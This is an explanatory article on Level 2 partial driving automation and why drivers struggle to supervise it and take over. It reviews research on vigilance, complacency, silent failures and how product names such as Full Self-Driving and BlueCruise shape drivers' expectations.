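# Taking over from a partly automated car: why drivers told to stay attentive struggle to do it

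## What partial automation asks of the driver

Partial driving automation steers, accelerates and brakes for long stretches while the driver watches the road and stays responsible for the driving. Examples include Ford's BlueCruise, General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). These systems have become common. In China their penetration rate in passenger vehicles has reached 70.5 percent, according to ministry data in Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

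Engineers and regulators call partial automation Level 2, on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The engineering society SAE International maintains the scale, and the current version is its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). A level describes what the driver and the system are each supposed to do, not how well the car drives. The manufacturer assigns the level, because no complete set of tests could establish it from outside. A driver who stops watching the road is therefore still the driver, and is being negligent. Even if a Level 2 system improves a great deal, it stays at Level 2 and the driver keeps the same duties until the manufacturer is prepared to lift them.

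### Who does what

SAE International divides real-time driving into six subtasks: steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and making the car noticeable with lights, horn and signals. The list excludes choosing the destination. Four broader jobs are enough to show how Level 2 differs from Level 3, which SAE calls conditional automation.

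| Job | Level 2 | Level 3, while active |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | System | System |
| Accelerating and braking | System | System |
| Watching for hazards | Driver, though the system detects some | System |
| Acting when the system errs or reaches its limits | Driver, with or without a warning | Driver, after a request or an obvious fault such as a burst tyre |

A Level 2 system continuously controls both steering and speed. Automatic emergency braking acts only briefly, and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car ahead, controls only speed.

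The driver's role in watching for hazards is less clear. A Level 2 car can detect a lorry ahead and slow down behind it, but SAE International describes this detection as limited, meaning that the system can't recognise or respond to some events. The driver has no complete list of those events, so the only safe policy is to watch for every hazard.

Under the standard, the driver's job is to "supervise" the system, which means monitoring how it performs, responding when it does something inappropriate, and doing whatever part of the driving it leaves undone. SAE International gives the example of a driver who brakes after noticing that adaptive cruise control is not keeping its distance in a bend. That driver has to monitor the road and the system at the same time. A supervising driver has to infer from the car's movement or a display whether it is about to brake, whereas someone driving manually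 knows because they make the decision.

The driver also decides whether the system is suitable for a given road. SAE International expects Level 3 systems to detect the limits of their operating conditions and not operate outside them, but it does not expect this of Level 2 systems.

Sources differ on how continuously the driver must watch the road. SAE International accepts that people driving manually read signs and adjust the heating without driving badly, and its concept of monitoring allows short glances away. Ford's manual for the 2022 Mustang Mach-E is stricter: "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times." The line appears in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of two crashes involving that model.

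At Level 3, the driver may look away until the car asks them to take over. They need only be receptive to that request, which SAE International compares to noticing a fire alarm without having been monitoring it. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter (2025) report in *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* that UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires at least 10 seconds for the handover. They found three manufacturers with Level 3 on the market in 2025: Honda in Japan, BMW in Germany, and Mercedes-Benz in Germany and two US states. The American Mercedes system worked only in conditions such as heavy motorway traffic, at up to 40 mph (64 km/h). Several Level 2 systems work in a much wider range of conditions, but their drivers must still watch the road.

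### Requests, overrides and silent failures

A takeover is the driver's return from supervising the car to controlling it, whether the driver or the system initiates the change. Researchers often use the word for quite different events.

Sometimes the car issues a takeover request, a signal to the driver to resume control. SAE International reserves the term "request to intervene" for Level 3, where the whole design depends on such requests. Level 2 cars issue similar signals, for instance when the system is about to switch off, but the driver cannot count on getting one.

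A driver overrides an active system by choosing to brake, steer or accelerate against what it is doing. Drivers may do this even when the system has made no error, because they are impatient or nervous or prefer another lane. The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of how many mistakes the car makes.

A silent failure is an error by the system that comes with no warning to the driver. The word "failure" reflects the driver's view more than the engineer's, since SAE International does not count a temporary lapse as a system failure if it results from the design limits of a Level 2 feature. For example, NTSB found that above 65 mph (105 km/h), the adaptive cruise control in Ford's 2022 Mach-E does not slow for a stationary vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges misidentified as cars, so the system is working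 as intended even when the driver is heading for a parked car. The owner's manual warns about the limits of cruise control in general terms but does not mention this one.

The same event can involve both a silent failure and an override, since a driver who catches a silent failure in time does so by overriding. The terms are still worth distinguishing because "silent failure" describes the car's behavior and "override" the driver's. In the worst cases, the car fails silently and the driver does not override it.

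Results from takeover requests do not carry over directly to failures that come without a warning. A request alerts the driver to the problem, so response times measured from the signal leave out the time the driver would have needed to notice it alone. A request also makes clear that the driver needs to act, whereas in a silent failure the driver must judge whether the car is about to brake late or not at all. The designer chooses how many seconds a request gives the driver, but without a request the driver has only what remains of the time to collision, which is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. At 74.7 mph (33.4 metres per second), a stationary car 100 metres ahead is 3 seconds away. The car would travel 334 metres in the 10 seconds of the UN rule.

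If some drivers never respond to a silent failure, the average response time includes only those who did, which makes the group's performance look better than it was. Findings about the later, physical part of a takeover, such as how steadily people steer once their hands are on the wheel, probably transfer better from takeovers with a warning to silent failures. A startled driver may still behave differently from one who was warned.

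In February 2024, a driver in San Antonio, Texas, was using BlueCruise 1.0 in a 2022 Mach-E on a trip that the NTSB later investigated. Twice the car displayed a prompt to hold the wheel, and each time it detected force from his hands within 2 seconds. More than five minutes later, the car hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph. Neither he nor the system braked, and the system that tracked his gaze issued no alert in the last 5 seconds before the crash. (The module that would have logged a forward collision warning saved no data from the crash.) This is only one driver, and holding the wheel is easier than taking over, but anyone who had tested him on the prompts alone would have considered him responsive.

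Drivers may miss such failures through overreliance, which means depending on the system beyond what it can do. An overreliant driver monitors too little, or intervenes late or not at all, often because attention drifts when the car drives well. But a driver may also be looking straight at the hazard. Every driver has a mental model, a working idea of what the system does, where it fails and what is left to the person. If the model is wrong, the result can be an expectation mismatch, in which the driver sees the hazard but wrongly predicts that the car will deal with it, so a louder inattention alarm would not help.

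### Systems on sale in December 2026

Both hands-on and hands-free systems require the driver to supervise, but only hands-on systems require hands on the wheel. Ford offers both under the BlueCruise name. Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that version 1.4 is the latest. The operating details below come from the NTSB and apply to version 1.0 in the 2022 Mach-E, so some numbers may have changed.

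The hands-on mode combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring, and Ford owners can use it without a BlueCruise subscription. It works on any type of road at up to 113 mph (182 km/h). It starts only if the lane has visible lines on both sides, the car is in the middle of the lane, and the driver is looking ahead and applying some force to the wheel. A driver monitoring system, meaning sensors and software that infer attention from steering-wheel force, touch, or the direction of the head and eyes, then keeps checking the driver. Ford's system uses wheel force and a camera on the steering column. After 15 seconds without force on the wheel, the driver gets an attention reminder, an alert to look at the road or hold the wheel.

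The hands-free mode has the same starting conditions, but once it is running only the camera checks the driver, who gets a reminder after looking away from the road for more than 5 seconds. It works only in what Ford calls Blue Zones, mapped stretches of divided highway that total about 210,000 km in the United States and Canada, according to EcoloAuto's *La techno en 500 mots*. Lane centring stays active when the driver also steers within the lane, a form of cooperative steering. If the driver accelerates past 80 mph (129 km/h), the system switches from hands-free to hands-on mode but keeps running. The driver can turn it off by pressing the brake, as with ordinary cruise control. Ford plans a second generation for 2027 that will drive from on-ramp to off-ramp, though Levin says in *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD* that the driver will still have to watch.

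Tesla's system covers much more of a trip, including city streets, junctions and parking. Tesla sells it as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, in the United States and as Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe and China. *Musk sees unsupervised Tesla FSD worldwide in 2027* (2026) reports that it is available in around 20 markets. Twelve European countries had accepted it by early December, and a first batch of cars in mainland China received it on December 4.

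The driver starts Tesla's Full Self-Driving by tapping a button on the touchscreen or pressing the right scroll wheel on the steering wheel, even from a parking space. A blue line on the screen shows the car's planned path. Tesla's instructions, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, list four ways to switch the system off: pressing the brake, pushing the gear stalk up, pressing the scroll wheel, or taking over the steering. A Tesla driver who steers around something therefore also ends the automation, whereas the driver of the 2022 Ford could nudge the wheel and keep it on. Pressing the accelerator has a smaller effect. When the newest software slows the car for a speed camera, pressing the pedal cancels the slowdown, according to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026).

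It is hard to say whether FSD counts as hands-on. Chinese drivers must keep both hands on the wheel. Tesla still calls it a "hands-on feature" in the manual for older Model S cars, but tells Model Y owners to remain attentive and ready to take over at all times. Since September 2026, FSD can also take over from the driver. Gear Live's *Tesla’s FSD Can Now Take the Wheel While You’re the One Driving* (2026) describes an update that lets FSD switch itself on when a collision is imminent and emergency braking may not be enough, or when the car's software classifies the driver as heavily distracted.

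None of this has changed the driver's role. A notice on the car's screen, reproduced by the software tracker Teslascope, reads, "It does not make your vehicle autonomous. Do not become complacent." Version 15, which began reaching American cars on November 21 according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), is also a Level 2 system. Tesla requires the driver to watch the road at all times and be ready to take over at any moment, but in its launch video for version 15 it tells drivers that the system is "9x safer than a human".

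## Why attention falls when the car drives well

Long before Level 2 cars existed, airline pilots and chemical plant operators did much the same job as a Level 2 driver. They watched a machine that nearly always worked and took over when it didn't. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that people do this job badly and that automation makes them worse at it.

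In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge observed that engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest, mostly monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. Citing Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, she held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

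Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use, especially judging the timing and size of control movements. A practised operator can move a process to a new setting in a few smooth steps, but one who is out of practice overshoots and has to correct. The operator also needs to understand the current state of the process, and Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to develop that understanding. A driver who looks up from a phone may have 3 seconds to do the same. For failures that develop within seconds and without warning, she thought only a reliable automatic response was adequate, and that engineers should not build the process if they couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

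Another of her ironies applies to drivers who are told that the car drives better than they do. Plant managers install an automatic controller because it outperforms the operator, then ask the operator to check its work. If the operator's judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should override the controller when the two disagree. The problem is milder in driving because anyone can see that a car is heading for a parked lorry. But a driver who trusts the car's braking more than their own has a reason to wait before stepping in.

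The comparison with industrial plants has limits. Most of today's drivers learned without automation and still drive manually some of the time, so their skills probably fade more slowly than their attention. A road is also busier to watch than a dial. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) found little overlap between classic vigilance research and the tasks used in experiments on driver vigilance.

### Vigilance, complacency and passive fatigue

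Attention can fail for several reasons that look alike from outside the car. In a vigilance decrement, the driver is trying to watch but getting worse at it. In complacency, the driver has come to feel that the car needs less watching and puts the effort into something else. In passive fatigue, the driver has too little to do and becomes drowsy or daydreams.

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether vigilance declined over time by having people watch for hazards from a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. By the end they detected 30 percent fewer hazards than at the start, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018), and they reacted more slowly. In another 40-minute simulation, which Rice Magazine describes, participants had to tell cars that had stopped dangerously at junctions from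 cars that had stopped safely. Their accuracy fell by 7 to 21 percent, and even in the first ten minutes it was at best about 88 percent.

Forty minutes of manual driving might dull people's attention too. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton later compared manual driving with Level 2 automation. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in their experiment detected hazards about equally well overall in both modes, but deteriorated faster with the automation. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues had people drive a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue on real roads, with and without the Level 2 system, while responding to a detection task. Performance also declined more over time with the automation on. The detection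 task is only a stand-in for hazards, so it doesn't show how many real ones a driver would miss.

The classic demonstration of complacency used a flight simulation on a personal computer. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults three tasks at once: keeping a target centred with a joystick, managing fuel, and watching four gauges for malfunctions. Automation handled the gauges. When it caught a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault. When it missed one, the equivalent of a silent failure in a car, the green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had 10 seconds to spot the shifted pointer and press a key.

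For some participants, the automation caught either 14 of every 16 malfunctions or 9 of every 16 throughout the experiment. For the others, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also to supervise the automation and catch any malfunctions it missed. After 40 minutes, people with the changeable automation were catching more than 80 percent of its misses. People with the steady automation did significantly worse from the second ten-minute block onwards. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the steady group improved but did not catch up.

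Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, added a comparison that separates complacency from poor vigilance. When people had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. So they were able to spot the failures, but they put less effort into watching the gauges when they had other work. These findings are causal because the researchers controlled how the automation behaved.

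In one experiment, participants whose automation caught 14 in 16 malfunctions monitored it no worse than those whose automation caught 9 in 16. Their performance depended instead on whether the automation's reliability stayed constant. This doesn't support the common claim that people monitor more reliable machines less well. The participants were also told to do other tasks, which drivers are not, so the result applies best to drivers who are already doing something else.

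The evidence on passive fatigue is less clear. *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*, a simulator study from the Technical University of Munich, is based on the idea that monotony can wear down attention just as hard work can. If so, a bored driver needs more to do rather than a rest. But participants in the 2018 hazard experiment rated supervising as demanding and stressful. In road tests reviewed in *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), McDonnell and colleagues measured a higher workload with partial automation than in manual driving, even after drivers had used the car for six weeks. The workload with automation had fallen since the first drive only on an easy stretch of interstate.

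### Why a more reliable car is harder to supervise

Failures in the flight simulation were very frequent. Even the better automation left two malfunctions uncorrected every ten minutes, which would be one every 5 miles in a car travelling at 60 mph (97 km/h). We can imagine two cars whose errors are rarer and come at random. One needs the driver to intervene every 100 miles on average, the other every 10,000 miles.

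| | One error per 100 miles | One error per 10,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in a year of 10,000 miles | 100 | 1 |
| Average time between errors at 60 mph | 1 hour 40 minutes | 167 hours |
| Chance of meeting no error in the first 1,000 miles | About 1 in 22,000 | About 90 percent |
| Chance that an error begins during a 5-second glance away at 60 mph | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 120,000 |

The driver of the first car regularly sees it make mistakes and gets practice at taking over. The driver of the second will probably see no error in the first 1,000 miles, and until one happens, cannot tell from experience whether the car errs rarely or never.

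Trust is calibrated when it matches what a system can do. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026), a study of Level 3 driving, reviews research showing that drivers who trust more tend to watch less. But calibrated trust would not be enough to keep a driver's eyes on the road. Someone who knows the exact error rate of the second car also knows that any single 5-second glance away from the road is almost certainly safe. One such glance per mile adds up to about an 8 percent chance each year that an error begins while the driver is looking away.

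The more reliable car is not necessarily more dangerous. If the driver of the first car catches 99 of every 100 errors, one gets through every 10,000 miles. The second car would have the same rate of uncaught errors if its driver missed every one. If its driver catches half, one gets through every 20,000 miles. The second car is a hundred times more reliable, but its rate of uncaught errors is only halved because its driver catches a much smaller share of them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

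### A month with Volvo's Pilot Assist

MIT's AgeLab and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, studied how people adapt to partial automation. Volunteers in the Boston area borrowed a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks and drove it as they would their own car. Its Pilot Assist system combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring and requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Cameras filmed the drivers, and analysts coded what they did on limited-access highways at more than 25 mph (40 km/h).

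IIHS announced the results for the first ten Volvo drivers in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). After a month with Pilot Assist, they were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and more than 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. These are corrected figures. IIHS originally reported more than twice and more than 12 times, but later found errors in the coding of the video. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues found no more disengagement with adaptive cruise control alone than in manual driving. This is only weak evidence that automated steering is the cause, because only four of the ten drivers used cruise control alone once they knew both systems, and they used it rarely.

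*Rinse and repeat* covers these ten drivers (group A) and 19 others. The percentages below are the share of driving time that drivers spent handling a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming or doing something similar.

| Group | Drivers | Hours on Pilot Assist | Weeks 1–2: manual | Weeks 1–2: Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4: manual | Weeks 3–4: Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2.6 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
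| B | 10 | 3.0 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C | 9 | 25.9 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

Much of Group A's threefold rise is due to its drivers' cautious start. By the last two weeks they were about as distracted with Pilot Assist as without it, and the remaining difference could easily be chance. In those weeks they had both hands off the wheel 6.2 percent of the time with Pilot Assist, against 0.6 percent in manual driving. The 17-fold figure compares the odds of having both hands off in these two conditions, as estimated by a statistical model, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3 to 88. IIHS's correction describes it as a change since the start of the trial, but the table in Reagan and colleagues' paper puts that change at about tenfold. The analysed Pilot Assist driving for those two weeks totalled about one hour for the whole group, so the drivers had both hands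 off the wheel for less than 4 minutes of it.

Group B's drivers kept their hands on the wheel practically all the time but still ended up distracted for a quarter of the time. Eating, grooming and other tasks without electronics rose from 1.1 to 24.0 percent of their time on Pilot Assist. A hand on the wheel is therefore weak evidence of attention. Drivers of a 2020 Tesla Model 3 learned to satisfy its reminders by nudging the wheel, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

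The figure of over 30 percent applies only to group C, nine people who were distracted for about a third of their Pilot Assist time from the beginning. They drove after two software updates, which made the lane centring drop out less often and the hands-on warnings more insistent. The researchers had also recruited this group for heavier highway driving, and their training had emphasised the system's benefits, while the earlier groups had heard more about its limits. The trial can't separate the effects of these differences. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people who spend a lot of time on roads where the system performs well may adapt faster.

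The trial also cannot establish that Pilot Assist caused the distraction. Drivers decided when to switch it on, and they may have chosen quiet stretches where they would have been distracted anyway. The coding recorded activities rather than gaze, so a person holding a phone counted as distracted even while looking ahead. The trial was also too short for drivers to learn much about rare errors. At the average speed in the data, all 29 drivers together covered roughly 2,000 miles on Pilot Assist. If the system had erred once per 10,000 miles, probably none of them would have seen an error.

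A newer experiment, *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026), found no decline in attention with experience. Drivers looked away from the road around 20 percent of the time in each of five partially automated drives. Those who had run into the system's limits looked away just as much as those who had not, although they looked more at the instrument cluster, perhaps to check what the system was doing. Five drives give a driver less experience with the system than a month does, and city streets give a driver more to watch than a highway does.

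### Looking in time and acting late

A driver can also look at the right thing and still respond late. In a University of Leeds simulator, Lee and colleagues had 48 people each complete four drives of about nine minutes through a town at 30 mph (48 km/h). Participants drove by day and after dark, both manually and with a hands-off Level 2 system. About once a minute, a pedestrian approached the road from either side or an oncoming car signalled a turn across the road. In half of these events, the pedestrian stopped short of the road or the car waited. The researchers told participants that the automation could not detect or respond to any hazard.

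Eye tracking showed no difference between manual and automated driving in how soon people first looked at the hazards that later developed. But with the automation on, they braked or steered later, by about 1 second for the pedestrian from the left and the oncoming car, and by 0.6 seconds for the pedestrian from the right. In manual driving they typically acted 0.6 seconds before the pedestrian from the left became an actual hazard, and with automation 0.4 seconds after. At 30 mph a car travels about 13 metres in that extra second. With automation, they were also less likely to react as a precaution to a pedestrian who then stopped at the kerb.

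Every participant drove in every condition, and the researchers balanced the order, so the delay can be attributed to the automation, at least in this simulator. Boredom is an unlikely explanation because the drives were short and the hazards frequent. Lee and colleagues suggest that drivers may have needed extra time to get their hands back to the wheel, or may have expected the car to respond despite the instructions. The second explanation would fit with earlier crashes by people who had their eyes on the hazard.

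The finding about gaze may not hold on busier roads, because participants had only one hazard to find at a time. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* summarises other research in which drivers using hands-off Level 2 systems looked less at the centre of the road and glanced less often at places that matter for safety.

### Choosing when to look away

Drivers tend to take up other tasks when they see no threat looming, as Reagan and colleagues note. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements* (Ebel, Berger and colleagues, 2022) describes work by Lin and colleagues on Level 2 driving, in which people tended to pause a side task when a hazard was urgent. When it was less urgent, they carried on but switched between the task and the road more often. The share of time spent distracted therefore probably overstates the danger somewhat, since someone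 distracted for a third of the time would probably be distracted during less than a third of the car's errors.

How dangerous it is to look away depends on whether the driver can see trouble coming. Research that Ebel and colleagues review found that drivers looked away more often and for longer when adaptive cruise control and lane centring were both on, and a longer glance gives a hazard more time to appear unseen. The system can also fail without warning where the driving looks easy. For example, the car may not react to a stopped vehicle on a straight, quiet motorway. In an experiment by Schwarz and colleagues (2023), which Reagan and colleagues cite, drivers using partial automation took up side tasks and then failed to recover from an unexpected failure, even though they had been told to watch for one.

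## How names, advertising and public statements shape what drivers expect

Lee and colleagues suggested that drivers may expect a car to respond to hazards even after hearing that it can't. Most people have ideas about automated cars long before anyone teaches them to use one. They have heard the product's name, seen the advertising and perhaps talked to a salesperson. Many Tesla owners also follow what the chief executive, Elon Musk, writes online.

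The wording of a message could affect safety by shaping the driver's mental model of the car, and so how much the driver trusts it. A driver who trusts the car more may watch the road less, and may then override the system late or not at all. Good evidence shows that wording changes what people believe. The evidence that it changes how closely they watch the road is mixed, and two experiments with real Level 2 cars found no reliable effect on how quickly drivers responded when they were needed.

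### What people infer from a name

*What's in a Name* (2017), an online survey, asked people how much automation they expected from various product names. They expected less from systems with "Cruise" in the name, and "Assist" left them unsure whether the system assisted the driver or the other way round. Later surveys looked at Autopilot, Tesla's name for an older driver assistance package. Nees (2018) found that consumers associated it with more automation than the names of rival Level 2 systems. Teoh (2020) found that people were more likely to think it safe to do other things at the wheel with a system called Autopilot.

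The British government commissioned a larger survey from the polling company Ipsos, which questioned 2,186 adults in March 2025. *What Does It Mean?* (Moss, Behailu and Jordan, 2026) reports how much attention respondents thought a driver must give when each of five systems is switched on. All five are Level 2, so the correct answer was "full attention".

| Name | No attention | Some attention | Full attention (correct) | Don't know |
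|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Self-Driving | 12% | 32% | 33% | 23% |
| Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 4% | 39% | 36% | 21% |
| Autopilot | 7% | 35% | 35% | 23% |
| SuperCruise | 5% | 25% | 34% | 36% |
| BlueCruise | 4% | 23% | 27% | 47% |

Tesla's names drew the most wrong answers, but people didn't necessarily understand BlueCruise better. It had the fewest correct answers because almost half the respondents had no idea. Among those who gave an answer, about 57 percent were wrong about Full Self-Driving and 49 percent about BlueCruise, a much smaller gap than in the raw figures.

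Most of the wrong answers were "some attention", which the survey explained as being ready to take over in some situations. That is close to the driver's job at Level 3. So the typical mistake was to imagine a car that needs a driver only now and then, rather than one that needs no driver at all.

Adding "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving left the total share of wrong answers at 44 percent, but the share of people who thought no attention was needed fell from 12 to 4 percent. In Ipsos's questions about particular activities, the share who thought the driver could take their hands off the wheel fell from 32 to 22 percent, and the share who thought the driver could use a hand-held phone fell from 18 to 12 percent. The word seems to correct the most extreme misunderstanding, but not to make many more people aware that they must watch all the time.

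These respondents were members of the public, and most had probably never used any of the five systems. Those who had driven a car with at least one assistance feature, such as adaptive cruise control, were more often wrong about Full Self-Driving (52 percent) than those who had not (38 percent). Among people who said they knew a great deal about self-driving cars, 59 percent were wrong. Part of the difference may be that people with less experience are more willing to say they don't know.

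### One car with two names

In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) tested what drivers believe after proper instruction and what they do in the car, neither of which a survey can show. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity funded largely by American motoring clubs, sponsored the experiment. The researchers recruited 90 drivers from around Washington, DC, none of whom had driven a car with a Level 2 system. The car was a 2018 Cadillac CT6 with Super Cruise, a hands-free system that works on mapped motorways and uses a camera to check that the driver is looking ahead. The researchers covered the Cadillac logos and invented two names for the system.

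Half the participants learned about "DriveAssist" and half about "AutonoDrive". In each half, some read a booklet, some watched a video and some went on a demonstration drive. The DriveAssist materials emphasised the system's limitations and the driver's responsibility, while the AutonoDrive materials emphasised its capabilities and how much work it would save. Both versions were accurate and included all the important safety information. In the DriveAssist video, the driver rests her hands in her lap near the wheel. In the AutonoDrive video, she puts them behind her head and smiles. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video is lively for most of the film but reads the part about limitations quickly and in a flat voice.

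After this training, 88 of the 90 participants correctly said that they could take their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals, but had to pay attention and be ready to act at all times. In the Ipsos survey, only about a third of people knew that SuperCruise requires full attention. The questions were worded differently and the participants were in different countries, but the contrast suggests that a few minutes of instruction can teach almost anyone the rule.

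The participants were much less sure about what the car would do. The researchers described eight situations that could lead to a collision, such as a deer walking towards the lane, and in all eight the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident that the system would avoid a crash. In most of them, the system probably would not have avoided one without the driver's help. The AutonoDrive group was also significantly more confident that the system would control the car properly in seven of 18 ordinary driving situations. One of the seven was a toll booth with a 10 mph (16 km/h) limit, for which Super Cruise does not slow down. If the materials had made no difference, 26 comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce one or two significant results on average, rather than 15.

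The AutonoDrive group was also more willing to talk on the phone, whether handheld or hands-free, to eat, and to drive faster than usual. People were reporting what they thought they would do, and the researchers did not measure phone use on the road.

Everyone then drove about 31 miles (50 km) on a quiet Maryland motorway, using the system for roughly 35 minutes with a researcher in the passenger seat. Analysts noted the position of the driver's hands and feet in four two-minute stretches of video. Near the halfway point, the car reached the end of its mapped area and handed back control without advance notice, signalling the handover with a beep and a flashing red light on the steering wheel.

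| Measure | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive | Is the difference reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hands away from the wheel, first stretch | 61% of the time | 81% of the time | Yes (p = 0.028) |
| Both hands away from the wheel, all stretches | 77% of the time | 88% of the time | Yes (p = 0.014) |
| Feet away from the pedals, all stretches | 54% of the time | 70% of the time | Yes (p = 0.013) |
| Took more than 5 seconds to hold the wheel after the handoff | 6% of drivers | 23% of drivers | Not shown (p = 0.22 for a 4-second limit) |

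The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the materials had no effect. The results for hands and feet are fairly convincing by this measure. But Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, so a driver with both hands in their lap broke no rule and may have been watching the road closely. The experiment did not compare where the two groups looked.

The result for slow responses is the most alarming and the least certain. The researchers set 4 seconds as the limit for an acceptable response, and the two groups did not differ significantly at that limit. They report percentages for 5 seconds but no separate significance test. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's fact sheet of the same title (2020) nevertheless lists slower responses among the effects of the AutonoDrive training, without mentioning the uncertainty.

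The experiment may have missed a real effect. The analysis of response times included only 76 people, because the researchers left out anyone who already had a hand on the wheel or was not using the system. Those with a hand on the wheel were the best prepared to take over. The DriveAssist group kept their hands near the wheel more often, so excluding drivers with a hand on the wheel may have hidden part of the group's advantage. The researcher in the passenger seat also told slow drivers to take the wheel, which cut short the longest responses. Some drivers may have waited because they expected the researcher to speak up if anything was wrong.

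How people learned did make a reliable difference. Those who had been on a demonstration drive were the least likely to respond within 4 seconds (p = 0.043), perhaps because they had watched a researcher use the system without trouble and were more relaxed. However, they were responding to a takeover request, not to a silent failure.

The experiment also can't show how much the name itself mattered, since the tone, the pictures and the demonstrator's manner all changed with it.

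### What drivers learn from using the car

In Singer and Jenness's experiment, driving the real car brought the two groups' expectations closer together, mainly because the more cautious DriveAssist group became more confident. After the drive, the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident than the DriveAssist group in only three of the eight collision situations. The AutonoDrive group's answers had not changed significantly, while the DriveAssist group had become more confident in five of the eight situations. The share of DriveAssist participants who wrongly thought the car would slow down for a tight bend if its speed was set too high rose from 27 to 62 percent.

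They could hardly have learned this on that road. The researchers suggest that a pleasant drive left people with a good general impression, which they then applied to situations they had not met. Singer, Tefft and colleagues (2024) confirm in *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System*, the journal version of the study, that most but not all of the differences between the groups remained after the drive.

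Recognising the exaggeration did not seem to help much either. After the drive, 42 percent of the AutonoDrive group said the system's name made it sound more capable than it was, compared with 11 percent of the DriveAssist group. The AutonoDrive group still overestimated the system more. These figures are for whole groups, so the drivers who noticed the exaggeration may not be the ones who overestimated the system.

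Experience can correct drivers' beliefs when it tests those beliefs. In a 2013 experiment that Singer and Jenness review, Beggiato and Krems gave 51 people accurate, incomplete or incorrect descriptions of adaptive cruise control before three simulator drives over six weeks. The groups began with very different ideas of what the system could do, but these converged towards the truth. People who had read the overstated description ended up trusting the system least, so a manufacturer that oversells a system may eventually lose some trust.

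In a second study, Beggiato and colleagues had 15 people drive the same real route ten times with adaptive cruise control. Their understanding of the system settled after about five drives, or 3.5 hours. They tended to forget limitations they had learned in training but never encountered on the road. This is a serious problem for a car that rarely makes mistakes, because most of its drivers would have time to forget the warnings before they encountered an error.

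A clearer display doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) put 16 people in a modified Volvo XC90 near Gothenburg. The car had a real Level 2 system, Volvo's Pilot Assist, and a simulated Level 3 system, in which a hidden person drove from the back seat. Each participant used two displays, one of which the researchers had designed to make the driver's responsibilities clearer. With both displays, some people left out necessary actions, took wrong ones or lost track of which system was on.

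Novakazi and colleagues concluded from interviews that the drivers' preconceptions were a major cause of the error. The sample was small, and it is easier to establish from an interview what a driver believed than whether the belief caused the error. But all the drivers had received an explanation of both systems before setting off, including that they remained fully responsible at Level 2.

### From trust to monitoring and takeover

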